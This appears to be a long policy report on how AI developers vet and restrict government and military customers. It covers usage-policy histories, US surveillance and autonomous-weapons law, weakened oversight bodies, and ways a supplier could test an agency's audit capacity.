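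Governments have good reasons to resist such a right. Israeli officials feared that a foreign court, or pressure from employees and shareholders, would make a supplier cut off services the state depended on. Berger (2025), in *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role*, argues that courts and internal watchdogs often defer to security agencies, which makes a technology company's refusal unusually important. He also warns that companies must be extremely careful before cutting off an agency that keeps sensitive data with them, and that agencies may stop relying on private suppliers if companies do this often. He adds that a company that objects to the surveillance itself, and not just to hosting it, might also have to worry about the agency's use of Word or Excel, so it is unclear where the company should draw the line.

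A narrower suspension clause could answer part of this concern. It could list the uses that justify suspension, limit suspension to the unit and service involved, and let the customer keep a copy of its data and reply to the evidence. Microsoft did most of these things in September 2025. Israel would probably still have preferred Nimbus, but a government that mainly wants to avoid a sudden loss of essential services might accept such a clause.

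The larger obstacle is competition. Google and Amazon beat Microsoft, reportedly in part because they were willing to accept Israel's conditions. When a government requires bidders to give up control, it selects the suppliers least able to restrain it, however carefully they assessed the customer. A developer can plausibly refuse such terms alone if its product is much better than the alternatives. Otherwise it needs its main competitors to insist on similar rights.

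The location of servers also affects which regulators and courts can intervene. In 2022 Israel's Justice Ministry warned that French and German laws on human rights in supply chains might lead to orders restricting cloud services to Israel, and that the Netherlands was preparing a similar law. Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands were within reach of foreign regulators. Nimbus puts the data centres in Israel and the contract under exclusively Israeli jurisdiction, which makes it harder for a supplier to get an independent court to decide a dispute over misuse.

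An AI developer that hosts its own model would have more leverage over an agency than Microsoft had as a storage provider. Unit 8200 could copy its recordings before Microsoft cut off its access, but an agency can't copy a model it has only used through the developer's servers. It would need another model of similar quality, and switching could take days or months, depending on how many suppliers had already agreed never to suspend the agency's access.

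## AI developers' first rules for government customers, 2018 to 2025

Google published rules on the use of its AI in 2018, before it bid for Nimbus. OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had all written their own rules for government work by the end of 2024. Almost all of these policies restrict what a customer does with a model, and some also distinguish between customers, usually by country. Only Anthropic announced that it was selecting individual agencies, and the public knows little about how it chose them.

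### Google after Project Maven

Google supplied some of the AI for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that analysed drone footage, partly to help find targets. *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) reported that thousands of Google employees signed a petition against the work in April 2018 and dozens resigned the next month. Google then confirmed that it would not renew the contract. According to AP, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published a set of AI principles days later.

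Google listed four kinds of AI that it would not "design or deploy":

- technology likely to cause overall harm, with an allowance for cases where the benefits substantially outweigh the risks
- weapons and other technology whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people
- surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms"
- technology whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights

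It would keep working with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

All four bans in Google's principles concern the technology and its use. For everything else, Google promised to weigh a product's purpose and likely use, how unique it was, how large its effects would be, and whether Google was selling a general tool or building a custom one. That list doesn't include who the customer is, though a reviewer could hardly estimate the likely use of a face-matching tool without knowing whether the buyer was a passport office or a secret police force. The principles therefore allowed due diligence on customers but did not require it.

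Google signed the Nimbus contract while these principles were in force. A ban on abusive surveillance has little effect if the supplier can't see the surveillance and has agreed not to cut it off.

In February 2025 Google dropped its list of banned AI applications. Google's *Responsible AI* explains that AI had grown from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology. This argument is better than critics tend to allow, because a ban based on a product's "principal purpose" is hard to apply to a model that writes emails and code for a billion people. However, the word "implementation" in the ban would arguably still have covered a version of the model built into a targeting system.

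Google now promises to assess "whether the benefits substantially outweigh potential risks". In 2018, it applied that test to technology likely to cause overall harm, and ruled out weapons and abusive surveillance whatever the benefits. Google's *AI Principles* also commit it to "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms", in line with international law and human rights. SiliconANGLE (2025) pointed out that this general commitment replaced the specific bans. "Due diligence" could include investigating a customer, but Google doesn't specify what it will check or which findings would stop a sale.

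In the revision, Google does refer to how countries are governed, writing that "democracies should lead in AI development" and that governments sharing values such as freedom and respect for human rights should work with companies. This is a weak preference about countries, since Google did not promise to refuse anyone. Paragon's experience in Italy shows that even a firm rule of selling only to democracies would not have helped Google identify which agencies to worry about.

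The 2018 principles also depended on staff who were willing to protest, because no outside body could enforce the principles. A former employee who resigned over Maven said that organising had become harder because Google had since shut many internal mailing lists and its internal social network (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). When Google agreed in 2026 to let the Pentagon use its models for "any lawful purpose", around a thousand people signed a letter of protest, but the company kept the contract.

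### OpenAI and Meta open the door

OpenAI started with a stricter rule than Google's. Until January 2024, its usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses as well as weapons development. A company with such a rule doesn't need to judge how well an army is governed, because it turns all armies away. OpenAI then deleted the phrase, a change The Intercept reported within days, but kept its bans on using its services to harm people or develop weapons. Armies could now become customers for uses those bans allowed, and OpenAI gave cybersecurity work with the Pentagon's research agency as an example.

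In October 2024 OpenAI published a statement on national security. The company offered to support the United States and its allies in line with democratic values, and kept its bans on harming people and developing weapons. The reference to democracy, like the one in Google's revision four months later, helps a reviewer choose between countries but provides no test to apply to a particular agency.

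OpenAI's rule on surveillance gave the customer's own government considerable influence over what was allowed. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump’s America* noted that OpenAI restricted "unauthorized monitoring of individuals", which may not rule out monitoring that is legal. If a legislature let its police read activists' messages without a warrant, the police could argue that their monitoring was authorised, and OpenAI would have trouble objecting under this rule unless it was prepared to judge the law.

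Meta's position was different because it releases the weights of its Llama models for anyone to download. Its acceptable-use policy forbade military use and espionage, but in November 2024 Meta made an exception for US government agencies and their defence contractors, and for a few close allies such as Britain and Australia. It added more allies in 2025. *Anthropic teams up with Palantir and AWS to sell AI* describes Meta's move as part of a wider rush by AI companies to win American defence customers.

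Meta's exception depends on which government the customer belongs to or works for, so it treats well-supervised and badly supervised agencies in the same country alike. Meta also had little to gain from closer vetting, because an agency it refused could download the same files as everyone else.

### How Anthropic's exceptions worked

The exceptions are based on the clause about a customer's "public mission and legal authorities", which was already in Anthropic's usage policy of 6 June 2024. An agency's mission is what it exists to do, and its authorities are the laws that empower it to do so.

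The exception Anthropic announced that month was for foreign intelligence analysis. For example, an analyst might want Claude to sort a foreign commander's intercepted messages for signs of an invasion. The general policy forbade anyone to "target or track" a person's communications without consent, which would rule this out. An analyst whose agency had the exception could do the work if the law authorised it. Anthropic's examples of permitted uses included combating human trafficking, identifying covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and warning of military activity early enough that there might be time for diplomacy.

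*Anthropic teams up with Palantir and AWS to sell AI* reports that an article in Anthropic's help centre listed a ban on domestic surveillance, in addition to the bans Anthropic had said would stay in force for these agencies.

The exceptions also applied "at present" only to models at AI Safety Level 2, a grade Anthropic assigns according to how dangerous a model could be. This excluded any model that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or that showed even low-level autonomous capabilities. The models Anthropic was offering to American intelligence agencies at the time, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet, were within the limit. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, then its most capable model, under the stricter safeguards of level 3, so under the original limit the exceptions would not have covered it.

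A cap of this kind is a sensible precaution for a supplier that doesn't fully trust its vetting, because a mistake about the customer does less damage if the model is weak. But both sides give up more with each new model, and an agency is unlikely to accept last year's model for long when other developers offer their best.

### How it chose the agencies

The help-centre article is the closest thing to a published selection test. *Anthropic teams up with Palantir and AWS to sell AI* gives "the extent of the agency's willingness to engage in ongoing dialogue" as one example of what Anthropic considers when it tailors restrictions. There were presumably other factors. Independent oversight of the agency is an obvious candidate, but the reporting does not confirm that Anthropic considered it.

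An agency's willingness to talk is worth checking because a developer that can't see how the agency uses its model depends on the agency to answer questions. An agency that won't discuss its plans before signing will probably be no more open afterwards. But this factor measures the agency's relations with its supplier, which could be excellent even if no court or legislature supervises the agency. An agency can also easily fake openness during a negotiation. A critic who reposted the article on the Effective Altruism Forum wrote that ranking agencies by cooperativeness was "lip service" until Anthropic had a proven mechanism for it.

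Anthropic's policy covers some of the customer's governance as well as how the customer uses the AI. Fitting a contract to an agency's legal authorities requires reading the laws that govern the agency, which is more than Google, OpenAI or Meta publicly committed to do. But those laws mainly establish what the agency may do. An intelligence service can have a clear legal mandate even if nobody outside it can check whether it stays within that mandate. Anthropic also promised to evaluate its partnerships and their effects regularly, but did not commit to publishing the results. Its present usage policy states that it "focuses on how our products and services are used".

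Critics noticed at the time that Anthropic had introduced the intelligence exception with "for example", so it could agree to others without announcing them. They were right to worry, since its later terms for Pentagon work allowed offensive cyber operations. Those terms may be consistent with the ban on "malicious" cyber operations that Anthropic kept in 2024, because a lawful military operation may not count as malicious, but a reader of the 2024 announcement would not have expected them.

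Anthropic trains Claude on a document it calls a constitution, which instructs the model to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic itself asks. According to *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026), Anthropic told TIME magazine that this constitution does not govern the models the company supplies to the Defense Department. Anthropic may well train other limits into those models. Still, the lack of a published safeguard is odd, because an army or intelligence service is better placed than almost any other customer to seize power.

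The Washington Times (2025) reported that when Anthropic announced its specialised Claude Gov models in June 2025, it said only people working in classified environments could use them. A security clearance is good evidence that someone can keep a secret, but no evidence that their agency obeys the law. It may also prevent staff from telling the supplier when the agency breaks the law.

### Foreign governments

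In May 2025 OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries. The programme offered to help governments build data centres and adapt ChatGPT to local languages and public services, in coordination with the US government. OpenAI presented it as a way to spread "democratic AI", which it said included preventing governments from using AI to amass control. Of all the policies up to the end of 2025, this comes closest to stating that how a customer governs matters.

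About two weeks later, OpenAI announced its first partner, the United Arab Emirates. The UAE is a federation of hereditary monarchies whose government had used European spyware against Ahmed Mansoor and then imprisoned him. If the democratic principle was a condition of entry, it is hard to see how the UAE met it. OpenAI could reply that the project was mainly a data centre, that Washington supported it, and that a country it turned away might build on Chinese models with no such principles attached. That is a serious argument for the deal, but it applies to almost any government, so it can't help a developer decide which governments to supply.

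Anthropic took a narrower approach, based on ownership. It forbids customers to give anyone access in breach of its Supported Regions Policy, which lists where it offers its models. In September 2025 it extended the restriction to companies more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in unsupported regions such as China. A Singapore firm 60 per cent owned by a company based in China would lose access, even if it did no business there.

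Anthropic argued that authoritarian states can compel companies under their control to share data and cooperate with intelligence services, so a private customer may in effect be a government customer. A percentage is also easy to check and leaves the sales team little room to argue. But the rule screens out governments that Anthropic has already decided not to serve, and doesn't help it assess the others, including the US government.

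### The Pentagon agreements and the police

By mid-July 2025 the US Defense Department had made agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. Anthropic's was a two-year contract for prototypes. The agreements were a large change for the companies from the petitions of 2018. They also made it easy for the department to compare the companies' terms. If one supplier refused a use that the others allowed, officials could see that the refusal was the company's choice, and they had at least three other suppliers to turn to.

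Anthropic soon stood out from other developers, though the public friction in 2025 was about policing. Its June 2024 policy had banned "any official local, state or national law enforcement application", with two exceptions. Police could use Claude for back-office work such as accounting, training and summarising documents. They could also use it to analyse data in searches for missing people, provided this did not impair anyone's civil liberties or human rights.

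These rules applied equally to all police forces, whether they had independent judges, warrants and a strong complaints body or none of these. This spared Anthropic from having to tell one police force that it trusted another more.

Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (August 2025) said that various exceptions had made it hard to tell what was permitted. The company rewrote that section of the policy but said it had not changed what was allowed. Surveillance, tracking, profiling and biometric monitoring remained restricted.

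The new wording took effect on 15 September. A day later, the news site Semafor published complaints from two senior White House officials. According to the summary by Edwards (2025) in *White House officials reportedly frustrated by Anthropic’s law enforcement AI limits*, the officials said that contractors working with agencies such as the FBI and the Secret Service had run into obstacles when they tried to use Claude for surveillance. Gizmodo also lists Immigration and Customs Enforcement among the affected agencies. The complaints came shortly after Anthropic had offered the federal government access to Claude for $1.

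One official objected that Anthropic was making a moral judgement about how law enforcement agencies do their work. Gizmodo replied that the judgement was as much legal as moral, since police have surveilled people without warrants before and a supplier has reason to protect itself. Both descriptions miss that Anthropic had judged a type of work and had not, at least in public, judged the FBI. The ban applied equally to an FBI agent with a warrant to monitor a suspected kidnapper and an officer tracking protesters on a hunch.

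Anthropic could have distinguished between those cases, because the clause that let it tailor restrictions covered government customers in general, not only intelligence agencies. It could have offered the FBI an exception for monitoring under a judge's warrant, with a log that an inspector general could read. Administration officials might have rejected that too, since they appeared to object to any limits set by a supplier. But Anthropic could have defended its terms by pointing to the warrant and the log, and could have told other agencies what they would have to change to get the same exception.

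## Legal limits and outside oversight of an agency, as they stand in 2025 and 2026

A developer that lets the FBI use its AI to monitor a suspect only under a judge's warrant is relying on the law that requires the warrant, so it needs to know who could change that law and whether it would find out about a change.

### Constraints by rank

In American law, a lower rule can't override a higher one. The table lists rules from highest rank to lowest, except that a court order takes the rank of the law the court is applying. The speeds are approximate.

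| Constraint | Who can change it | How fast | Would the supplier know? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitution | Congress and the states by amendment; the Supreme Court by reinterpretation | Years for an amendment; one day for a ruling, after a long case | Yes |
| Statute | Congress, with the president's signature or over a veto | Usually months or years | Yes, apart from classified annexes |
| Court order | The same court or a higher one | Days to months | Usually, but the surveillance court often works in secret |
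| Executive order or presidential memorandum | The president alone | One day | Usually, but some are classified |
| Department directive | The department's leaders | Weeks or months; a waiver can take a day | If the department publishes it |
| Unpublished legal opinion | Government lawyers | One day | Only through a leak or a later release |

Even the top row can change quickly. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court overruled a 1935 precedent that had let Congress protect some officials from dismissal (Congressional Research Service, *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*, 2026). The ruling also weakened one of the overseers a supplier might have relied on.

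Executive orders are weaker than they look. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) points out that an order can't create new compulsory rules or penalties unless a statute already gives the president that power. An order may not bind the president either. In 2007 Senator Sheldon Whitehouse disclosed a Justice Department position that a president who departs from an executive order has modified or waived it, and needn't issue a new one. An executive order cited in a contract may therefore no longer describe what the agency does.

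Departments can also act while they wait for Congress. The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to run the military's drone efforts. A new command of this type needs a statute, but according to an internal memo of 30 November 2026, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not legislate. The public knows about the memo because a reporter obtained it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

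Unpublished legal opinions are the most dangerous for a supplier. After the attacks of September 2001, President Bush authorised the National Security Agency (NSA) to intercept some Americans' international communications without court orders. Justice Department lawyers wrote secret opinions calling this lawful, and officials sent letters of assurance to the telephone companies that helped. The New York Times revealed the programme in December 2005. Customers sued the companies, and Congress gave them retroactive immunity in 2008. A developer bound by an "all lawful uses" term could end up in the same position, and it would be unwise to count on Congress granting immunity again.

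A simple test is to cross out every limit that the executive branch can change alone and see what is left.

### Surveillance and the commercial-data gap

The Fourth Amendment bars unreasonable searches and usually requires police to get a warrant from a judge, who must find probable cause. It protects people in the United States and Americans abroad, but generally not foreigners abroad.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) governs most wiretapping for intelligence purposes in the United States. To tap a resident's phone, the government must show a special court probable cause to believe that the person is an agent of a foreign power. Section 702, which Congress added in 2008 and must renew periodically, lets agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad through American companies without a court order for each target. The court approves only the general procedures.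 The agencies also get messages that these targets send to people in the United States.

Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan issued in 1981, covers most of what remains, including much interception abroad. Agencies follow procedures that the attorney general approves, and no court reviews them in advance.

None of these clearly stops an agency from buying data about residents. An intelligence analyst could use phone location records to find out who attended a protest. Under *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the government generally needs a warrant to make a phone company hand over a week of a customer's location records. But weather apps and games also collect locations, and data brokers sell them. Agency lawyers argue that *Carpenter* concerned records the government had compelled a company to produce, whereas a broker sells willingly and other customers can buy the same data.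 The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it read the case this way.

Other rules still leave agencies room to buy personal data. A purchase usually falls outside FISA's definition of electronic surveillance. Another statute bars phone and internet companies from volunteering certain customer records to the government, but it doesn't cover most data brokers. The Defense Department's procedures under Executive Order 12333 count information that the public can buy as "publicly available". The Privacy Act of 1974 limits how agencies keep records on individuals, but it lets intelligence and police bodies exempt many of their files. Bloch-Wehba (2026), in *Reinvention Blueprint No. 3*, argues that the Act urgently needs wider coverage and independent oversight.

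The agencies' reading is open to challenge. In *Carpenter* the Court relied heavily on how much location records reveal about a person's life, and they reveal just as much when the government buys them. But the practice has continued. Letters released in January 2024 confirmed that the NSA was buying some records of Americans' internet use. The House passed a bill that April to require a court order for such purchases, but the Senate never voted on it.

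The labour involved used to limit what an agency could do with location data bought from brokers. The records typically carry an advertising number instead of a name, so someone had to work out where each phone spent the night, match that to an address and look up who lived there. A language model with the right tools could do this for a whole city. The agencies consider both the purchase and the analysis lawful, and on that reading an "all lawful uses" term permits both. If the developer doesn't count the executive order and the procedures under it as safeguards, very little is left to protect a resident whose data is for sale.

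### Weapons and Directive 3000.09

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) stresses that American policy does not prohibit weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. The main limit is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires the department to design such weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

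The word "appropriate" is deliberately flexible. According to the Congressional Research Service, it does not require a person to control the weapon manually. A commander can exercise judgement by deciding where, when and why to use the weapon.

The directive's strictest procedure applies to weapons that choose their own targets. If an officer sends a drone against one particular column of enemy tanks, the drone is semi-autonomous because a person picked the target. If the officer tells it to attack any tank in a ten-kilometre square, it is autonomous, because naming a general class of targets doesn't count as picking one. The under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the second drone before formal development. It needs approval again before use, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research.

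Before the first approval, the three officials check, among other things, that the design allows for human judgement and accounts for risks to people and objects that aren't targets, and that department lawyers have done a preliminary legal review. Before the second, they check test results, training and whether operators can switch the weapon off. Some autonomous weapons, such as a supervised system that shoots down missiles aimed at a crewed ship, don't need either approval.

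Much of what a language model would do for an army falls outside this procedure. The directive doesn't cover cyber operations or software that isn't a weapon system. Even in a weapon system, a model may find and rank targets without triggering the senior review, as long as an operator selects which ones to engage. An officer who approves 200 suggestions an hour would have 18 seconds for each, and the weapon would still count as semi-autonomous under the directive. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the whole chain from detection to attack as a weapon system. *Trump’s AI mandate*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, argues in effect that better definitions won't be enough and that the Pentagon should build human control into the systems.

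The directive is less binding than a statute because the people it restrains can rewrite it. The deputy secretary can waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent military need. The reviewers all work for the department, and an outsider would struggle to get a court to enforce the directive. It is also hard to tell how often the reviews have constrained anyone. Breaking Defense (2023) reports that a Pentagon spokesperson told it in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through one. Either nobody had proposed a weapon that qualified for review or the department had been granting waivers.

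Congress requires the secretary to tell the defence committees within 30 days about any change to the directive, and to report every year until 2029 on the approval and use of lethal autonomous weapons. According to AGORA, a database of AI laws, a later statute requires notice of a waiver within 30 days, with the reason, the weapon and the expected duration. These duties make it harder to change the directive quietly, but a weapon could be in use under a waiver for weeks before Congress heard of it, and nobody has to tell the supplier.

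The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. A week later Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth asking how he would reduce the risks if the new version sped up deployment, shortened testing or limited commanders' judgement. It is unclear from the public record whether the department met the 3 September deadline, so a supplier should ask which version is in force before relying on the 2023 text.

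A statute may replace some of this. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the existing review into law, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The bill would also require weapons to record how they selected targets and bar AI from ever deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. However, it urges the military to make the most of autonomy, and it is less specific on domestic surveillance than rival Democratic bills. Unless Congress enacts something like it, little remains after the crossing-out test except the law of war and some reporting duties.

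### The government's rules on its own AI

Civilian agencies follow memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. For "high-impact" AI, such as a system that affects someone's benefits or liberty, an agency must test the system before deployment, assess its likely effects, train its operators and keep monitoring it. People should also have a way to contest decisions. The agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements.

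M-25-21 exempts national security systems. By statute, these include systems used for intelligence, commanding forces and weapons, but not those used for routine administration such as payroll. The exemption depends on the system as well as the agency, so M-25-21 can apply to a model in the Pentagon's payroll software but not to the same model on an intelligence network.

President Biden had issued separate rules for those systems in October 2024, in National Security Memorandum 25 and an accompanying framework. The framework banned some uses, including tracking people solely because they exercised rights such as free speech, and required safeguards for other high-impact uses. Trump's June 2026 memorandum rescinds Biden's memorandum "and associated guidance", which almost certainly includes the framework.

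The replacement policy was due within the same 90 days. It should match the civilian rules "to the extent appropriate", and the order doesn't require anyone to publish it. A classified annex was also due. A supplier without cleared staff may therefore not be able to read the rules its customer follows.

The new memorandum forbids national-security agencies to use AI for censorship or for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities". Like OpenAI's rule against "unauthorized monitoring", the surveillance ban adds little to existing law, and it would still allow agencies to buy location data. The memorandum also creates no rights enforceable in court. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, calls its assurances on civil liberties lip service. This is a little harsh, since the memorandum makes commanders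 and agency heads answerable for meeting those obligations, although they answer to the president who issued it.

### Overseers outside the agency

| Overseer | Can it stop a programme? | Access to secrets | Since January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional committees | Not alone, but Congress can cut off money or change the law | Extensive for the intelligence and armed services committees; a president can confine some covert-action notices to eight leaders | The president's party has controlled both chambers |
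| Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court | Yes, if FISA covers the surveillance | It sees what the government files | The president still cannot dismiss its judges |
| Government Accountability Office (GAO) | No | Broad for most agencies, restricted for intelligence | Its head's 15-year term ended in December 2025 |
| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | No | Broad, including classified counterterrorism programmes | It lost its quorum |

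Congress has the strongest formal powers of these, but using them fully takes a majority that wants to act. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* reported in April 2026 that Congress was far from passing limits on military AI. The Senate committee's draft two months later was a step forward. A single committee can still demand documents and embarrass an agency. Members who learn of abuse in a classified briefing generally can't tell the public or a supplier.

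The surveillance court is the most secure of the four. Its members are federal judges with life tenure, whom the chief justice assigns to the court for seven years. But it hears mostly from the government and depends heavily on the government to report its own errors. In an opinion released in 2023, the court described more than 278,000 improper FBI searches of Section 702 and related data, most of which Justice Department reviewers had uncovered. The court has no role in data purchases or in most of what agencies do under Executive Order 12333.

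GAO works for Congress, so a president can't easily control it. It can sue most agencies for records, but not for files that the president designates as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. It is a good source on whether a department manages its programmes competently, but it provides little information about what an intelligence unit does with a model.

The Board's decline should worry a supplier most, because its main work was publishing. Congress created it in 2004 to review whether counterterrorism programmes protect privacy. According to Lawfare, the Board's former chairman says its first inquiries after Edward Snowden's leaks led the government to declassify more than 100 facts. Outsiders can use such facts to check an agency's assurances.

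In January 2025 Trump removed the Board's Democratic members, which left it with one member. It needs three to do most of its work. Travis LeBlanc, one of those dismissed, explained in Tech Policy Press' *Watching the Watchers* that the remaining member could issue a statement in her own name but not a Board report.

LeBlanc and another removed member, Edward Felten, sued. Their complaint alleged that the dismissals were meant only to deny the Board a quorum and keep Congress and the public uninformed (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*). Judge Reggie Walton ruled for them on 21 May 2025. He wrote that unlimited power to dismiss members would make them "beholden to the very authority" they oversee (The Record's *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*).

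His order was in force for about six weeks, until the D.C. Circuit suspended it on 1 July while the case continued. The Supreme Court had recently found that the government faces a greater risk of harm from reinstating a dismissed official than the official does from being kept out of office, and the D.C. Circuit (2025) saw no reason to treat the Board differently. The appeal was then put on hold pending *Trump v. Slaughter*.

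That decision makes it harder for LeBlanc to win. The Supreme Court held that Congress could not protect members of the Federal Trade Commission from dismissal without cause, even though the statute did so expressly. The Board's statute has no such clause, and Walton had inferred the protection from its purpose and structure. LeBlanc's best remaining argument is probably that the Board only investigates and advises, while the Commission enforces the law. In mid-November, *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026) still urged the court to preserve the Board's independence.

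Winning in court might not restore the Board. Felten's term had already expired, and the statute let him stay on only until January 2026. Reinstating LeBlanc would have given the Board two members, one short of a quorum. It would still need new appointments from the president, whose agencies it reviews.

### A British comparison

Britain gives judges a larger role in individual decisions. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister's interception warrant generally takes effect only after a judicial commissioner, a serving or former senior judge, has approved it. In an urgent case the interception can start first, but the commissioner must rule within three working days. The commissioners' office also inspects agencies and publishes an annual report. A prime minister normally can't dismiss a commissioner without a vote in both Houses of Parliament.

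British law closes part of the commercial-data gap. An intelligence service generally needs a warrant, approved by a commissioner, to keep and examine a bulk personal dataset, even one it bought. The records in such a dataset are mostly about people of no intelligence interest. A 2024 amendment created a lighter procedure for datasets in which people have little or no expectation of privacy. The warrant requirement covers only the intelligence services, so police buying the same data don't need this warrant.

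The commissioners review the minister's conclusion that surveillance is necessary and proportionate, rather than deciding from scratch whether it is wise. If a commissioner refuses approval, the minister can ask the chief commissioner to reconsider. Still, a developer supplying a British service could ask for the warrant covering a dataset the service had bought, while an American agency asked the same thing might truthfully answer that it doesn't need one.

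### What rule-of-law indices can tell a supplier

Few developers will study the surveillance law of every country that wants their model, so they may be tempted to rely on an index instead. The World Justice Project surveys households and legal experts and scores countries from 0 to 1, partly on how well legislatures, courts and independent auditors limit the government. V-Dem, a research project based at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, asks experts similar questions, such as whether the executive obeys court rulings.

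These scores help a supplier decide where to look first. A fall over several years is a good reason to reopen a contract. The component on limits to government matters more than the total, which also reflects things like crime and the speed of civil courts. The supplier should also check the margin of error, since a gap of a few places between two countries may not reflect a real difference.

An index gives each country a single score, so, like Paragon's rule of selling only to democracies, it can't distinguish between agencies. The NSA and the National Park Service share the same American score. Households can report whether local police take bribes but know nothing about a classified programme, and most outside experts know little more. Indexes are also slow to reflect changes. The Board lost its quorum within days in January 2025. A supplier waiting for the next edition of an index would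 have learned of this late, or not at all, since the change might have been too small to affect the score.

A developer could reasonably refuse foreign customers below some minimum score without a full inquiry. Above that minimum, the score shouldn't shorten the inquiry into an intelligence service, because the people who answer the surveys can't see much of the service's secret work.

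## An agency's audit capacity and leadership, 2025 and 2026

An intelligence service's own auditors can often see work that no index measures. Audit capacity requires good logs, people other than the operators to read them, and an agency that responds to the findings. This depends heavily on the agency's leaders, who decide how many auditors to employ and what to show them.

### The parts of audit capacity

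| Part | Test | Evidence a supplier could request | What classification may hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete logs | Each entry links a user and a model version to the prompt, the output and any action the model took | A sample log from a practice account | All real entries |
| Retention | Logs outlast the slowest likely investigation, and operators can't delete them | The retention schedule and the deletion settings | Schedules for secret programmes |
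| Readers | Enough cleared staff understand the logs | Headcount, training and the number of logs they reviewed last year | Names, and headcounts in some units |
| Independence | The auditor doesn't report to the operators' commander and can open logs without permission | The organisation chart and the rule that grants access | Examples of access in practice |
| Duty to act | A named official must answer each finding by a deadline | The number and age of open recommendations | The findings themselves |

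Records of a model's actions matter most when it works as an agent. Suppose an officer asks a model to find a suspect's associates, and it runs 40 database searches and returns a list of six names. If the log contains only the request and the list, an auditor can't tell whose files the model opened.

A supplier without cleared staff can't read real logs, but it can ask the agency to run a drill. An agency employee enters a request that the contract forbids into a practice account, without warning the auditors. The supplier learns whether the auditors found the request and how many days they took, without seeing any secrets. Because an agency can prepare for a drill, the supplier learns more from a failure than from a pass.

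The Federal Records Act already requires each American agency to keep "adequate and proper documentation" of its decisions and essential transactions in any format. An employee who wilfully destroys a record can go to prison for up to three years. House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) set out both rules in a letter to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). However, an agency could argue that an analyst's discarded prompts don't document a decision, so a supplier should ask for a retention period that explicitly covers prompts, outputs and actions.

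The letter also accuses the department of repeatedly refusing to cooperate with the committee's requests, and demands written assurance that nobody has destroyed or will destroy records. The accusation comes from political opponents, who have announced closer oversight in the next Congress, according to Federal News Network's *DHS to face aggressive investigations, oversight in next Congress* (2026). A supplier can check the claim fairly easily by asking the department which requests it has answered.

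### Inspectors general

On 24 January 2025 President Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general, including those at all but two cabinet departments. An AP story carried by TribLive reports that each received the same two-sentence email citing "changing priorities". The law requires a president to give Congress 30 days' notice and explain the dismissal. Government lawyers argued that he needed no cause and didn't have to wait.

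Eight of the 17 sued. Judge Ana Reyes ruled on 24 September 2025 that Trump had broken the law but declined to reinstate them. According to Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025), she held that being unable to work for 30 days was not irreparable harm. She also pointed out that Trump could give proper notice and remove them again a month later. The notice rule therefore gives Congress, and perhaps a supplier, some warning of a dismissal, but it can't keep an inspector general in office.

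The inspector general offices kept working after their heads left. The Pentagon's inspector general was among those dismissed, but its office still published a damaging report on the department's civilian-harm programme in May 2026. The State Department also lost its inspector general, and its office later documented the backlog in reviewing Israeli units. A supplier should therefore judge an office by what it publishes and what access it gets, as well as by how its head left. But published reports can't show which inquiries a cautious acting head decided not to open.

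### Cuts to the internal offices

Other internal offices lost much of their staff. The figures below for the weapons-testing office come from Military Times (2025). *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program* (Fadel and Bowman, 2026) is the source for the Pentagon's civilian-harm specialists, and The Intercept (2026) is the source for its civilian-protection centre. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project compiled the DHS figures.

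| Office | Before the cuts | After | Restoration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon operational test office | 94 | 46, under an order of May 2025 | None announced; a workforce analysis was under way in June 2026 |
| Pentagon civilian-harm specialists | More than 150 | About two dozen | A plan for about 70, unsigned at the end of August 2026 |
| Civilian Protection Center of Excellence | 40 | 9 by the end of 2025 | None by July 2026 |
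| DHS civil-rights office | 147 | 9, reported in November 2025 | About 40, according to later court records |
| DHS detention ombudsman | 118 | 5 | None found in the same records |

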